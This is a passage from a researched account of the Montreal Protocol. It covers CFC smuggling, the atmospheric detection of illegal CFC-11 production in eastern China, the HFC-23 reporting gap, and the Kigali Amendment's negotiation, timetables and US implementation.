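CFC smuggling into the United States began before the phase-out took effect, because Congress had taxed CFCs heavily and smugglers could profit by evading the tax. The first known prosecution of CFC smugglers under the Clean Air Act involved 100 tons of CFC-12, according to *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994).

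Smuggling CFCs was very profitable after the phase-out. CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico, where companies could still make them legally, and $13 to $20 on the American black market, the Minnesota Daily reported. In Europe in 1997, a trader could buy CFC-12 from China for $2 a kilogram and sell it for $35, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023).

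Much of the early supply came from Russia. Brokers in Europe bought newly made gas from Russia and declared it as recycled, because recycled gas does not count towards a country's consumption. One British company obtained a licence to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, which had no programme for recovering used gas on anything like that scale. Brokers then shipped the gas through Florida, supposedly on its way to Latin America or the Caribbean, and sold it in the United States.

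When American agents concentrated on Miami, smugglers moved to the Mexican border. A customs official told the Christian Science Monitor about a taco stand in Tijuana where customers could also buy a one-pound can of Freon and walk back across the border with it.

Smuggling slowed the phase-out but came nowhere near cancelling it. Estimates of the volume smuggled are rough. American authorities put it at 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994 and 1995, and officials later estimated about 9,000 tonnes of CFCs for 1996. Industry analysts estimated that Europe's black market took 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. Even the highest of these estimates add up to only about 30,000 tonnes a year, whereas electronics companies and other users cut their annual consumption of CFC-113 alone by 150,000 tonnes between 1988 and 1992.

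The United States prosecuted smugglers much more vigorously than Europe did. In September 1996 prosecutors charged a Miami company, Refrigeration U.S.A., and three people with illegally importing more than 4,000 tons of CFC-12 and evading over $22 million in tax, according to *Freon Tax Fraud Scheme Leads to Indictment of Four in Miami* (1996). Between 1998 and mid-2003, American courts convicted 119 defendants and imposed $40 million in fines and a total of 76 years in prison.

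The first European trial ended only in 2001. The German company Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years, and told buyers the gas was recycled from German military stocks. A Belgian customer became suspicious of the Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested. The gas was too pure to have been recycled. Taifun's director received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. At the prices of the time, the CFCs alone could have brought in about $21 million more than they cost.

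### Import and export licences

In 1997 the parties agreed that by 2000 every country should license its imports and exports of controlled substances, including used and recycled gas. Exporting and importing countries could then compare records, and customs officers could legally seize any shipment without a licence.

It is hard to judge how much the licences reduced smuggling. The Environmental Investigation Agency thinks international action was already having an effect by the late 1990s, before the licences were due, and credits much of this to American prosecutions and new European rules against selling CFCs. Licences did not stop traders from mislabelling the gas. In 2005 the agency's undercover investigators approached a Chinese company that had used up its export licence, and its sales manager offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a. China's agreement with the Multilateral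 Fund to end CFC production by 2007 dealt with the supply more directly.

Some smuggling had little to do with the phase-out. India taxed CFC imports at 54 per cent and Nepal at 5 per cent, so traders brought the gas into Nepal and smuggled it back over the border into India, often by handcart. They moved an estimated 880 tonnes this way between early 1999 and mid-2000. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes over the same period, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Comparing its import and consumption figures would have revealed the problem.

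Since 2006 governments have been able to use a voluntary UNEP system to check each other's licences before a shipment leaves. Officials from 11 countries reported in 2019 that it had prevented more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade. A study for the parties had recommended going further, with licences for goods in transit and a central office to check every shipment. The parties supported these ideas in principle in 2007 but never carried out most of them.

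### Illegal trade today

Smugglers have since moved on to HCFCs and HFCs as governments limited each. When the European Union cut its supply of HFCs, prices rose, reaching six to thirteen times their 2015 level by 2018. European authorities seized more than 918 tonnes of HFCs between 2018 and 2020. A representative of the HFC producer Koura estimated that a single illegal shipment could earn €200,000, while the fine could be as low as €5,000.

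Nobody knows the full extent of the illegal trade, because countries report cases voluntarily. Between 2002 and early 2023, 46 parties told the Secretariat about 559 cases involving about 1,781 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency used public records to count 638 seizures in 73 countries, totalling 5,866 tonnes. The parties ask only for fully proven cases, which may explain part of the gap, but a threefold difference in weight suggests that many governments do not report.

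The parties tried to agree on stronger measures in November 2025 but did not finish. A year later in Kigali, Cameroon presented a proposal from the African countries to fight illegal trade through licensing, customs training and other measures, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. The negotiations also covered data reporting. The parties could not agree even on a decision limited to voluntary measures and will take up the matter again in 2027, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

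## Atmospheric monitoring and the unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Parties report their own production and trade, and the Implementation Committee has done little to verify the figures. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check because CFCs that leak anywhere end up in the same atmosphere. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects flasks of air about once a week at a dozen remote sites and analyses them in Boulder, Colorado. A separate international network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), analyses air at its own stations.

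Scientists can therefore estimate emissions in two ways. For a bottom-up estimate, they add up what countries report making and using, and assume how fast it leaks. For a top-down estimate, they calculate from the measured concentration how much gas must have entered the air. If the two estimates differ by more than their uncertainties, either some of the reports or assumptions are wrong or scientists have misunderstood how the atmosphere removes the gas.

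### Working out emissions from the air

The simplest top-down method treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box:

emissions = yearly change in the burden + burden ÷ lifetime

The burden is the total mass of the gas in the air. Dividing it by the average lifetime of a molecule gives the mass that sunlight destroys each year. For CFC-11, the burden is about 5,400 thousand tonnes and the lifetime about 52 years, so sunlight destroys about 104 thousand tonnes a year. This agrees with the 2 per cent a year that the Associated Press (2018) reported. Without emissions, the burden would fall by 104 thousand tonnes a year. If it falls by only 40 thousand, emissions must have replaced the other 64 thousand.

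The main weakness of this calculation is the lifetime, which could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. The table shows how much this uncertainty affects the result for a yearly fall of 40 thousand tonnes and for a slower fall of 27 thousand.

| Lifetime (years) | Destroyed each year (thousand tonnes) | Emissions if the burden falls by 40 | Emissions if the burden falls by 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
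| 43 | 126 | 86 | 99 |
| 52 | 104 | 64 | 77 |
| 67 | 81 | 41 | 54 |

The emissions estimates in the table vary by a factor of two, but in every row the slower fall in concentration implies 13 thousand tonnes more emissions. Scientists can therefore be much more confident that emissions have risen than about how large they are.

In practice, researchers use several boxes. A three-box model has one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a gas released mostly in the north is slightly more concentrated there. If emissions rise, this difference grows, giving researchers a second sign of the increase.

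### A decline that slowed

By the 2010s, nearly all remaining emissions of CFC-11 should have come from its bank, the gas still held in old equipment and foams. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and the treaty required all countries to stop by 2010. The bank held about 1,420 thousand tonnes in 2008, mostly in insulating foam. Assuming a leak rate of 3.2 per cent a year, it would have released about 45 thousand tonnes in 2008 and about 36 thousand in 2015. This decline in emissions should have made the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fall faster each year.

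Instead, the fall slowed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration had dropped by a steady 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Their three-box model put emissions at 54 ± 3 thousand tonnes a year in the earlier period and 67 ± 3 thousand in 2014–2016. The increase was 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes, or about 25 per cent. (The concentration itself never rose, although Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* refers to an increase in it.)

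The team considered several other explanations before attributing the emissions to new production. One was a change in atmospheric circulation. CFC-11 breaks down only in the stratosphere, so if less air circulated through it, the gas would last longer and its concentration would fall more slowly even with constant emissions. The researchers tested this with two three-dimensional atmospheric models driven by weather records. Changes in circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But with emissions held constant, the difference in concentration between the hemispheres did not grow in any of the simulations, whereas the measured difference had grown by 50 per cent.

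Old foam might also have started leaking faster, for example because builders were demolishing insulated buildings. For the bank to explain the measurements, the fraction leaking each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolition should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories can make some CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals such as HCFC-22, but the team expected the amounts to be small.

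The best clue to the location of the emissions came from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where autumn winds sometimes bring pollution from Asia. Eastern Asia emits large amounts of HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane, and levels of the two had risen and fallen together in air samples there every autumn since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

Montzka and his colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who had not worked on the paper, told the Associated Press that this was "rogue production".

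### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country was responsible or how much it was emitting. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, reports from the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, which had caught Chinese CFC traders in an undercover investigation in 2005, suggested that Chinese manufacturers of plastic foam were still using CFC-11. Such reports can reveal who is using a chemical and why, but not a country's total emissions.

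To measure that total, scientists need a station close to the source and downwind of it, with instruments that sample the air many times a day. Two stations met these conditions, Gosan on a South Korean island and Hateruma on a Japanese island. Such a station records the background concentration when the wind blows from the open ocean, and a higher one when it blows from an industrial region that is emitting the gas.

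The size of these spikes also depends on the weather, because a strong wind dilutes a plume and still air concentrates it. Researchers feed weather records into a computer model that traces each parcel of air back over the places it crossed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a station reads 230 parts per trillion in ocean air and 236 in air from one province. If the model calculates that a source of 1,000 tonnes a year in that province would have added 2 parts per trillion that day, the difference of 6 means the province is emitting about 3,000 tonnes a year. With thousands of readings from different wind directions, researchers can adjust a map of emissions until the simulated readings match the real ones.

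Rigby and colleagues published the results of this method in 2019. Some of the researchers wrote in Dialogue Earth that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The readings could not show which industry was responsible, so the main evidence of how the gas was used was still the reports on foam makers.

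The finding was awkward for the treaty as well as for China, because the Multilateral Fund had already paid to close the country's CFC plants.

### China's response and the fall in emissions

According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry disputed the measurements but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties for illegal producers. The government had already begun inspections in late 2018, before Rigby's team published its results. Inspectors found and closed some illegal plants.

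Emissions soon fell. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) combined NOAA and AGAGE data and corrected the estimates for changes in the winds. A second team published a regional analysis at the same time, using four versions of the plume calculation.

| CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
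| Years of high emissions | 69 ± 10 (2014–2018) | about 15 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

Most of the ± 10 in the global figures comes from uncertainty about the lifetime of CFC-11, which would raise or lower all three rows together, so the changes between rows are more certain than the figures themselves. Emissions rose by 13 ± 7 thousand tonnes, then fell by 18 ± 6 thousand between 2018 and 2019 alone. The wind correction also showed that changes in circulation explained somewhat less of the increase than the 2018 paper had allowed for. The pandemic cannot explain the fall, which was complete before the end of 2019.

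It is hard to show that exposure and inspections caused the entire decline in CFC-11 emissions. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and often produce some CFC-12 as well. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, and they began to fall one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018, possibly before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Montzka and colleagues credit tougher enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere. That is plausible, but Chinese inspectors found much less production than the atmospheric measurements implied.

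Much of the increase also remains unattributed. Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 30 per cent of the later fall, so other, unidentified regions probably contributed too. These could include the rest of China, because Gosan and Hateruma can reliably monitor only an area with about 35 per cent of the country's population.

The amount produced is even less certain, because foam traps most of the gas used to make it. Montzka and colleagues estimate that illegal producers made between 25 and 100 thousand tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. They also estimate that this added 90 to 725 thousand tonnes to the world's bank, the gas held in foam and other products, which will leak out for decades. If the illegal production has stopped, it will add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the atmosphere.

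### Why detection took so long

CIRES, a research institute that works closely with NOAA, calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty. Russia had broken the limits on a larger scale in the 1990s, but it warned the other parties in advance, so the CFC-11 case was the first known large violation that someone had tried to hide.

Montzka said that the treaty appeared to have passed "a major test". That is a fair description of the response, since emissions returned to their earlier level within about a year of the first paper, but it is too generous about detection, which was slow. Emissions began to rise in 2013, Montzka was presenting the puzzle at conferences in 2016, and the first paper appeared in 2018. It took another year before anyone could publish an estimate for eastern China.

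Part of the delay was unavoidable because natural changes in the winds can look like a rise in emissions of this size for three to five years, and scientists need to rule that out before they accuse a country of breaking a treaty. Measurement error alone should not have delayed detection for long. Error in the global average makes a single year's emissions uncertain by only 1.5 to 3 thousand tonnes, much less than an increase of 13 thousand.

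The rest of the delay came from the way the treaty checks compliance. A government that does not know about an illegal factory, or prefers not to know, will not report one to the Implementation Committee. The scientists who found the emissions worked for research programmes, and no treaty body had asked them to look for violations. They could trace the global increase to a country only because a suitable station happened to be downwind of the factories. In The Conversation (2019), researchers acknowledged that the case had exposed shortcomings in the monitoring networks' ability to detect regional emissions.

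### A larger gap for HFC-23

The networks have since revealed a bigger discrepancy, which the parties have not resolved. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. It does not harm the ozone layer, but the Kigali Amendment requires producers to destroy it as far as practicable. Parties reported a total of 1,003 tonnes of by-product emissions for 2024. Air measurements imply about 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, according to TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026).

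Uncertainty about HFC-23's lifetime cannot explain this gap. The gas lasts for more than two centuries, so almost all of what is emitted in a year stays in the atmosphere and raises the concentration. In 2023 the concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion, equivalent to roughly 12,000 tonnes across the whole atmosphere, so emissions must have been at least that high even if none of the gas broke down.

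TEAP also looked for sources missing from the reports, such as factories that turn HCFC-22 into ingredients for non-stick plastics. Adding every known source raises the bottom-up total to only 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes, which leaves about 10,000 tonnes unexplained. TEAP now questions whether the parties' reported data are complete.

The two methods had agreed well for about twenty years before 2015. For part of that time, a UN carbon-trading scheme paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23 and verified that they had done so. Around 2015, a few developing countries began to report destroying more of the gas, eventually over 15,000 tonnes a year more. Yet global HFC-23 emissions were 4,000 tonnes higher in 2023 than in 2014. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations: factories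 destroyed less than governments reported, or emissions from some other source grew. The first seems more likely, since TEAP has found no other source that grew at the right time, but nobody has proved it.

Regional measurements only partly narrow down the problem. The table compares the by-product emissions that some producing countries reported for 2023 with estimates based on atmospheric measurements.

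| Country | Reported for 2023 (tonnes) | Estimated from the air (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 902 | 5,600 ± 700 (eastern part only) |
| South Korea | 0 | 230 ± 20 |
| United States | 44 | none available |
| India | 0 | none available |
| Russia | 0 | none available |

The comparison is inexact because the reports cover only certain chemical plants, while the measurements cover every source in a region. But eastern China alone emitted about six times what the whole country reported, and the difference makes up 40 ± 10 per cent of the global gap. The regional estimates together account for only 43 ± 10 per cent of the world's HFC-23 emissions. India reported no emissions from five plants, and no recent measurement can verify this. Argentina and Mexico also make HCFC-22, and there are no recent independent estimates of their HFC-23 emissions.

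In Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged countries to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements, but left this voluntary. They also asked the scientific panel for further analysis.

### The state of the networks

The stations that track CFCs and HFC-23 depend heavily on the United States. NOAA runs one of the two global networks, and NASA has long helped to pay for the other. Cuts to American science budgets could therefore weaken both at once. Having two networks with different sites and instruments mattered in 2018 and again in 2021, because the results from each could be checked against the other's.

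A different set of ground stations measures ozone itself, as Halley Bay did in the 1980s. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that this network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Losing these stations would make it harder to tell whether the ozone layer is recovering as expected, though it would not make illegal CFC production harder to find.

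Governments have known since the CFC-11 case that they need more stations near possible sources. Ray Weiss, one of AGAGE's lead scientists, said in a University of Bristol statement (2021) that the parties were already taking steps to extend measurements to key regions. The parties adopted a decision on regional monitoring in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A year later in Kigali, they discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in developing countries.

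The parties also discussed who would run and pay for the stations, who could use the data, and who would be liable if something went wrong. These questions are sensitive because a station can reveal violations by its host country or a neighbour, which may cause problems for the host government. They could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the meeting ended without a decision on new stations.

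## HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Companies adopted most HFCs as replacements for chemicals that the Protocol was phasing out. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat, so in Kigali in October 2016 the parties agreed to cut HFC production and consumption by 80 to 85 per cent over about three decades.

### From CFC-12 to HFC-134a

The global warming potential (GWP) of a gas is the warming that a kilogram of it causes over 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Under the treaty text, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), parties must use the values below.

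| Refrigerant | Ozone-depletion potential | Global warming potential |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

Not every substitution reduced warming. Many air conditioners in buildings used HCFC-22 and later switched to R-410A, an equal mixture of HFC-32 and HFC-125. The switch ended the ozone damage but slightly increased the warming per kilogram. R-410A has a GWP of about 2,090, the average of 675 for HFC-32 and 3,500 for HFC-125.

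Scientists could have foreseen that HFCs would warm the climate. Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, partly because of their carbon–fluorine bonds, which HFCs also have. In 1997 governments included HFCs in the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that limited industrial countries' emissions. It was harder to foresee how many people would buy air conditioners that used HFCs.

HFCs were still much better than CFCs. Replacing a kilogram of CFC-12 with a kilogram of HFC-134a cuts the warming by 87 per cent, so use would have to grow almost eightfold to cancel the gain. Waiting for a perfect substitute would have prolonged the damage to both ozone and climate.

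The choice of HFCs over hydrocarbons is harder to defend. Hydrocarbons cause very little warming, and German refrigerator makers had already shown that they worked. They are flammable, but this matters less in a kitchen refrigerator than in a supermarket system, which holds far more refrigerant. HFCs were therefore a reasonable choice for large systems in the 1990s but a poor one for most new household refrigerators by the end of the decade. The Protocol gave companies no reason to prefer hydrocarbons, because HFCs and hydrocarbons both have an ozone-depletion potential of zero.

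### Why an ozone treaty took on HFCs

In 2009 two island states, the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. According to IISD (2009), they argued that this would achieve several times the emission cuts sought in the Kyoto Protocol's first period. The advocacy group IGSD pointed out that no treaty limited HFC production, since Kyoto covered only emissions. The Montreal Protocol already had rules for controlling production, and its parties had experience with the same industries. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal in 2010.

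The obvious objection to controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol was that they do not deplete ozone. Supporters could cite the Vienna Convention, under which parties coordinate policies against the adverse effects of changes to the ozone layer, including effects on climate. This argument was strained, because HFCs warm the climate directly rather than by changing the ozone layer.

A better argument was that the Protocol had helped create the problem by pushing companies from CFCs and HCFCs to HFCs. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016), the American delegation in Kigali proposed a preamble about the climate effects of this transition, but withdrew it after other delegates questioned it. The parties did not need to settle the legal argument, because they could agree to widen their own treaty, and an amendment would bind only the states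 that ratified it.

### India and the Gulf states

India was the most persistent opponent of the proposals. With China, Argentina and others, it blocked formal talks on them in 2011 (IISD, 2011). The next year India, China, Brazil and others objected that HFCs were outside the Protocol's scope (IISD, 2012). In 2013 India asked the parties to remove the subject from their agenda, and its chief delegate argued that the treaty was specifically for ozone-depleting substances (Radhakrishnan, *Montreal Protocol*, 2013).

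India also had a practical reason to object. According to The Indian Iris, it wanted governments to deal with HFCs under Kyoto, which required only industrial countries to cut emissions. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries would have to cut HFCs too, though later and with financial help.

The Gulf states worried that the alternatives might not work well enough in extreme heat. The United Arab Emirates said finding suitable ones would take exceptional effort. Saudi Arabia, supported by several other countries, wanted the treaty's technology panel (TEAP) to estimate every cost of conversion.

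India eventually proposed its own amendment, with a 15-year transition for developing countries. In Dubai in November 2015, the parties agreed to negotiate an amendment during 2016. By April 2016 they had agreed in principle on an exemption for hot countries, which addressed the Gulf states' main concern before the parties settled the timetable.

TEAP then compared the rival proposals. It estimated that the North American timetable for developing countries would avoid emissions equivalent to 75.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and cost the Multilateral Fund $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion. India's timetable would avoid only 26.1 billion tonnes and cost $9.3 billion to $14.2 billion. Each tonne avoided would cost about eight times as much under India's plan, probably because a later start would let more factories adopt HFCs, and the Fund would then have to pay to convert them. The estimates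 left out some costs, such as project preparation, and the European Union disputed several of the assumptions.

In July 2016 Latin American and Pacific island countries wanted developing countries to freeze their HFC use in 2021, while India wanted to wait until 2031, according to a table by the Shakti Foundation. In Kigali most developing countries accepted a freeze in 2024, and India and nine others were given until 2028. Millennium Post's *Differentiated and legally binding* attributes the deal to a last-day meeting between John Kerry, the American secretary of state, and Anil Dave, India's environment minister. More than 40 ministers were present, so negotiators could not stall by saying they needed to consult their capitals. The parties adopted the amendment at 6:54 a.m. on 15 October.

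### Four timetables

The amendment has two timetables for industrial countries and two for developing ones. The limits apply to both consumption and production.

| | Most industrial countries | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC use in | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
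| Plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit (% of baseline) | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Next limits | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

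Parties measure HFCs by their warming effect because every HFC would count as zero in ODP-tonnes. Ten tonnes of HFC-134a count as 14,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and ten tonnes of HFC-32 as 6,750. A country can therefore meet part of its target by switching to HFCs that cause less warming.

The baseline includes a share of HCFCs to leave room for the HFCs that will replace them. Suppose a developing country's average HFC use in 2020–2022 was equivalent to 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and its HCFC baseline was 20 million. Its HFC baseline is 10 + 0.65 × 20 = 23 million tonnes. Under the freeze it can more than double its HFC use, and after the 10 per cent cut in 2029 it can still use 20.7 million tonnes.

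In 2016 the baseline years for developing countries were still in the future, so governments had a reason to let HFC use rise, since a higher baseline would allow more use later. India's group can also keep its use at 70 per cent of its baseline until the end of 2046, and must then cut it to 15 per cent in a single year. Such a late and steep cut is credible only if companies start converting long before the deadline.

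### How the amendment reuses the Protocol

The delays for developing countries follow the same principle as the grace period for CFCs, with an extra exemption for hot countries. A country qualifies if its peak monthly temperature exceeds 35 °C in an average of at least two months a year over ten years. It can then postpone the limits for certain equipment for an initial four years, but the Multilateral Fund will not pay to convert that equipment in the meantime. No country had made full use of the exemption by the end of 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*.

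The Multilateral Fund also pays for work on HFCs. Eligible costs include compensation for displaced workers and training in the safe use of flammable refrigerants. Russia wanted contributions for HFCs to be voluntary, and the European Union replied that many countries had agreed to the amendment only because they expected the money. Russia dropped its proposal but stated for the record that HFCs did not fall under the Protocol's mandate.

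From 1 January 2033, parties to the amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it. That is five years after the later of the freeze dates for developing countries. The ban required at least 70 ratifications, which the amendment has long exceeded. The parties can also tighten the HFC limits by adjustment, as they did for CFCs.

### HFC-23 and the carbon credits

Manufacturers make HCFC-22 (CHClF₂) by replacing two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform (CHCl₃) with fluorine. In a small share of the molecules, fluorine replaces the third as well, which produces HFC-23 (CHF₃). HFC-23 has a GWP of 14,800, the highest of any HFC on the amendment's list.

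Factories could burn the HFC-23 cheaply but had little reason to do so until the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism gave developing countries carbon credits for cutting emissions. Industrial countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own targets. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned thousands of credits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 300 tonnes of HFC-23. The HCFC-22 sells for $20 million at $2 a kilogram. Destroying the HFC-23 earns 300 × 14,800 = 4.44 million credits, which bring in $44.4 million at $10 each. The plant has a reason to make HCFC-22 that nobody needs, or to run the process so that it yields more HFC-23. The extra income also lets it sell HCFC-22 more cheaply, which makes substitutes less attractive.

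To limit this, the scheme excluded new plants and capped the share of HFC-23 that could earn credits, but critics still accused some plants of producing extra gas for the money. IGSD noted in 2009 that India and China had made large profits from the credits. The European Union stopped accepting them in 2013.

Factories did destroy HFC-23 under the scheme, but at many times the cost of an incinerator. Paying for the equipment directly would have been cheaper and would not have rewarded extra production. The Kigali Amendment takes this approach by allowing the Multilateral Fund to cover the costs of destroying HFC-23.

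Since 2020 parties to the amendment have had to make sure that HCFC and HFC factories destroy their HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". During the talks, Switzerland proposed zero emissions from process vents, Saudi Arabia worried about the cost, and Belarus doubted that anyone could measure compliance with a limit as low as 0.1 per cent of output. The final text contains no numerical limit, which makes a violation hard to prove. The roughly 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year that TEAP cannot explain would warm the climate as much as 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

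### The tenth anniversary

By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. The other 22 include Iran, Iraq and Qatar, which have the latest deadlines, as well as Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Fund had approved 91 first-stage national plans for reducing HFCs.

The amendment has not yet required any developing country to cut HFCs. Most are in the freeze that began in 2024, and the group that includes India is still in its baseline years. Only industrial countries have faced large mandatory cuts, so the amendment's main test will come after 2029.

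The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate from the 2022 scientific assessment that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The estimate is the difference between projected temperatures with and without HFC controls, as The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) explains. It assumes full compliance and depends on how much HFC countries would otherwise have used, which nobody can observe. Some countries would have restricted HFCs under national law anyway, so the amendment's own contribution may be smaller.

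Officials sometimes claim that the amendment could avoid up to 1 °C of warming, but that figure includes the effect of more efficient cooling equipment, which the HFC limits do not require. Manufacturers often have to redesign equipment for a new refrigerant, which is a good opportunity to make it more efficient.

### The dispute over American rules

Congress passed an HFC law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, in 2020, before the United States ratified the amendment. The Act requires EPA to reduce the total supply of HFCs and allows it to regulate how companies manage them and restrict their use in particular products, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines and Weakens Coverage for HFC Regulations*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that upheld EPA's implementation of the Act, as Kurt (2026) reported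 in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*.

In May 2026 EPA loosened the product restrictions it had adopted in 2023, calling the earlier deadlines "burdensome and unrealistic" in a fact sheet, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). New supermarket systems must meet a GWP limit of 1,400 from January 2027. The stricter limits of 150 or 300, depending on the system, will return in 2032, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026).

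Some businesses that sell and install cooling equipment have sued to overturn parts of the revision. HARDI (2026), which represents distributors, argues that letting supermarkets buy more HFCs while the law reduces the total supply will leave less for everyone else. A contractors' group in the same lawsuit cites EPA's forecast that the delays will raise refrigerant prices by 12 to 24 per cent by 2029. EPA had justified the revision partly by pointing to rising prices, according to Mondaq. The plaintiffs reply that the restrictions on commercial refrigeration could not have made groceries more expensive because they had not yet taken effect.

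These companies support another part of the revision, which lets contractors install existing stocks of older air conditioners, so they are not asking for stricter rules in every area. Several states and NRDC have also sued, as Gray (2026) reported in *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*.

The revision does not by itself put the United States in breach of the Kigali Amendment, which limits total production and consumption but lets each country decide where to make the cuts. But supermarket systems last for many years, so those installed before 2032 will need HFCs for repairs when the supply is much smaller. This may increase pressure on Congress to relax the limits.

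### What the newest refrigerants leave behind

Chemical companies now sell hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) as replacements for HFCs. HFOs also consist of hydrogen, fluorine and carbon, but hydroxyl quickly attacks the double bond between two of their carbon atoms. Most therefore last only days or weeks in the air and cause little warming. In Kigali, Australia opposed listing HFOs because they were alternatives to the most damaging HFCs, and India wanted the text to state that they would not be controlled. The parties left them off the list.

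The concern is what HFOs break down into. HFO-1234yf, which has replaced HFC-134a in many new cars, turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). The two molecules have nearly the same mass, so a kilogram of leaked refrigerant produces about a kilogram of TFA. HFC-134a also produces TFA, but much less per kilogram. Rain washes the acid into soil and water, where no known natural process breaks it down at a significant rate.

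Known concentrations of TFA are mostly far below those that harm aquatic life in laboratory tests, so the present danger appears small. But the acid accumulates, and removing it from drinking water is difficult and expensive. If later research finds harm at lower concentrations, banning HFOs will not remove the TFA already in lakes and groundwater. This is a good reason to use hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide or ammonia where engineers can manage their risks, and HFOs only where they cannot.

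## What the treaty has achieved and what still threatens the ozone layer

People who call the Montreal Protocol a success may mean that factories stopped making ozone-depleting chemicals, that chlorine in the stratosphere is falling, that ozone is returning, or that people and plants escaped harm. The evidence is strongest for the end of production. Chlorine levels lag production by decades, ozone also depends on the weather, and the harm avoided can only be estimated by modelling a world without the treaty.

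### Production and chlorine

The head of the Ozone Secretariat said in Kigali in November 2026 that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. That figure excludes substances used as feedstock to make other chemicals. Factories still produce these in large amounts, so total production has fallen much less.

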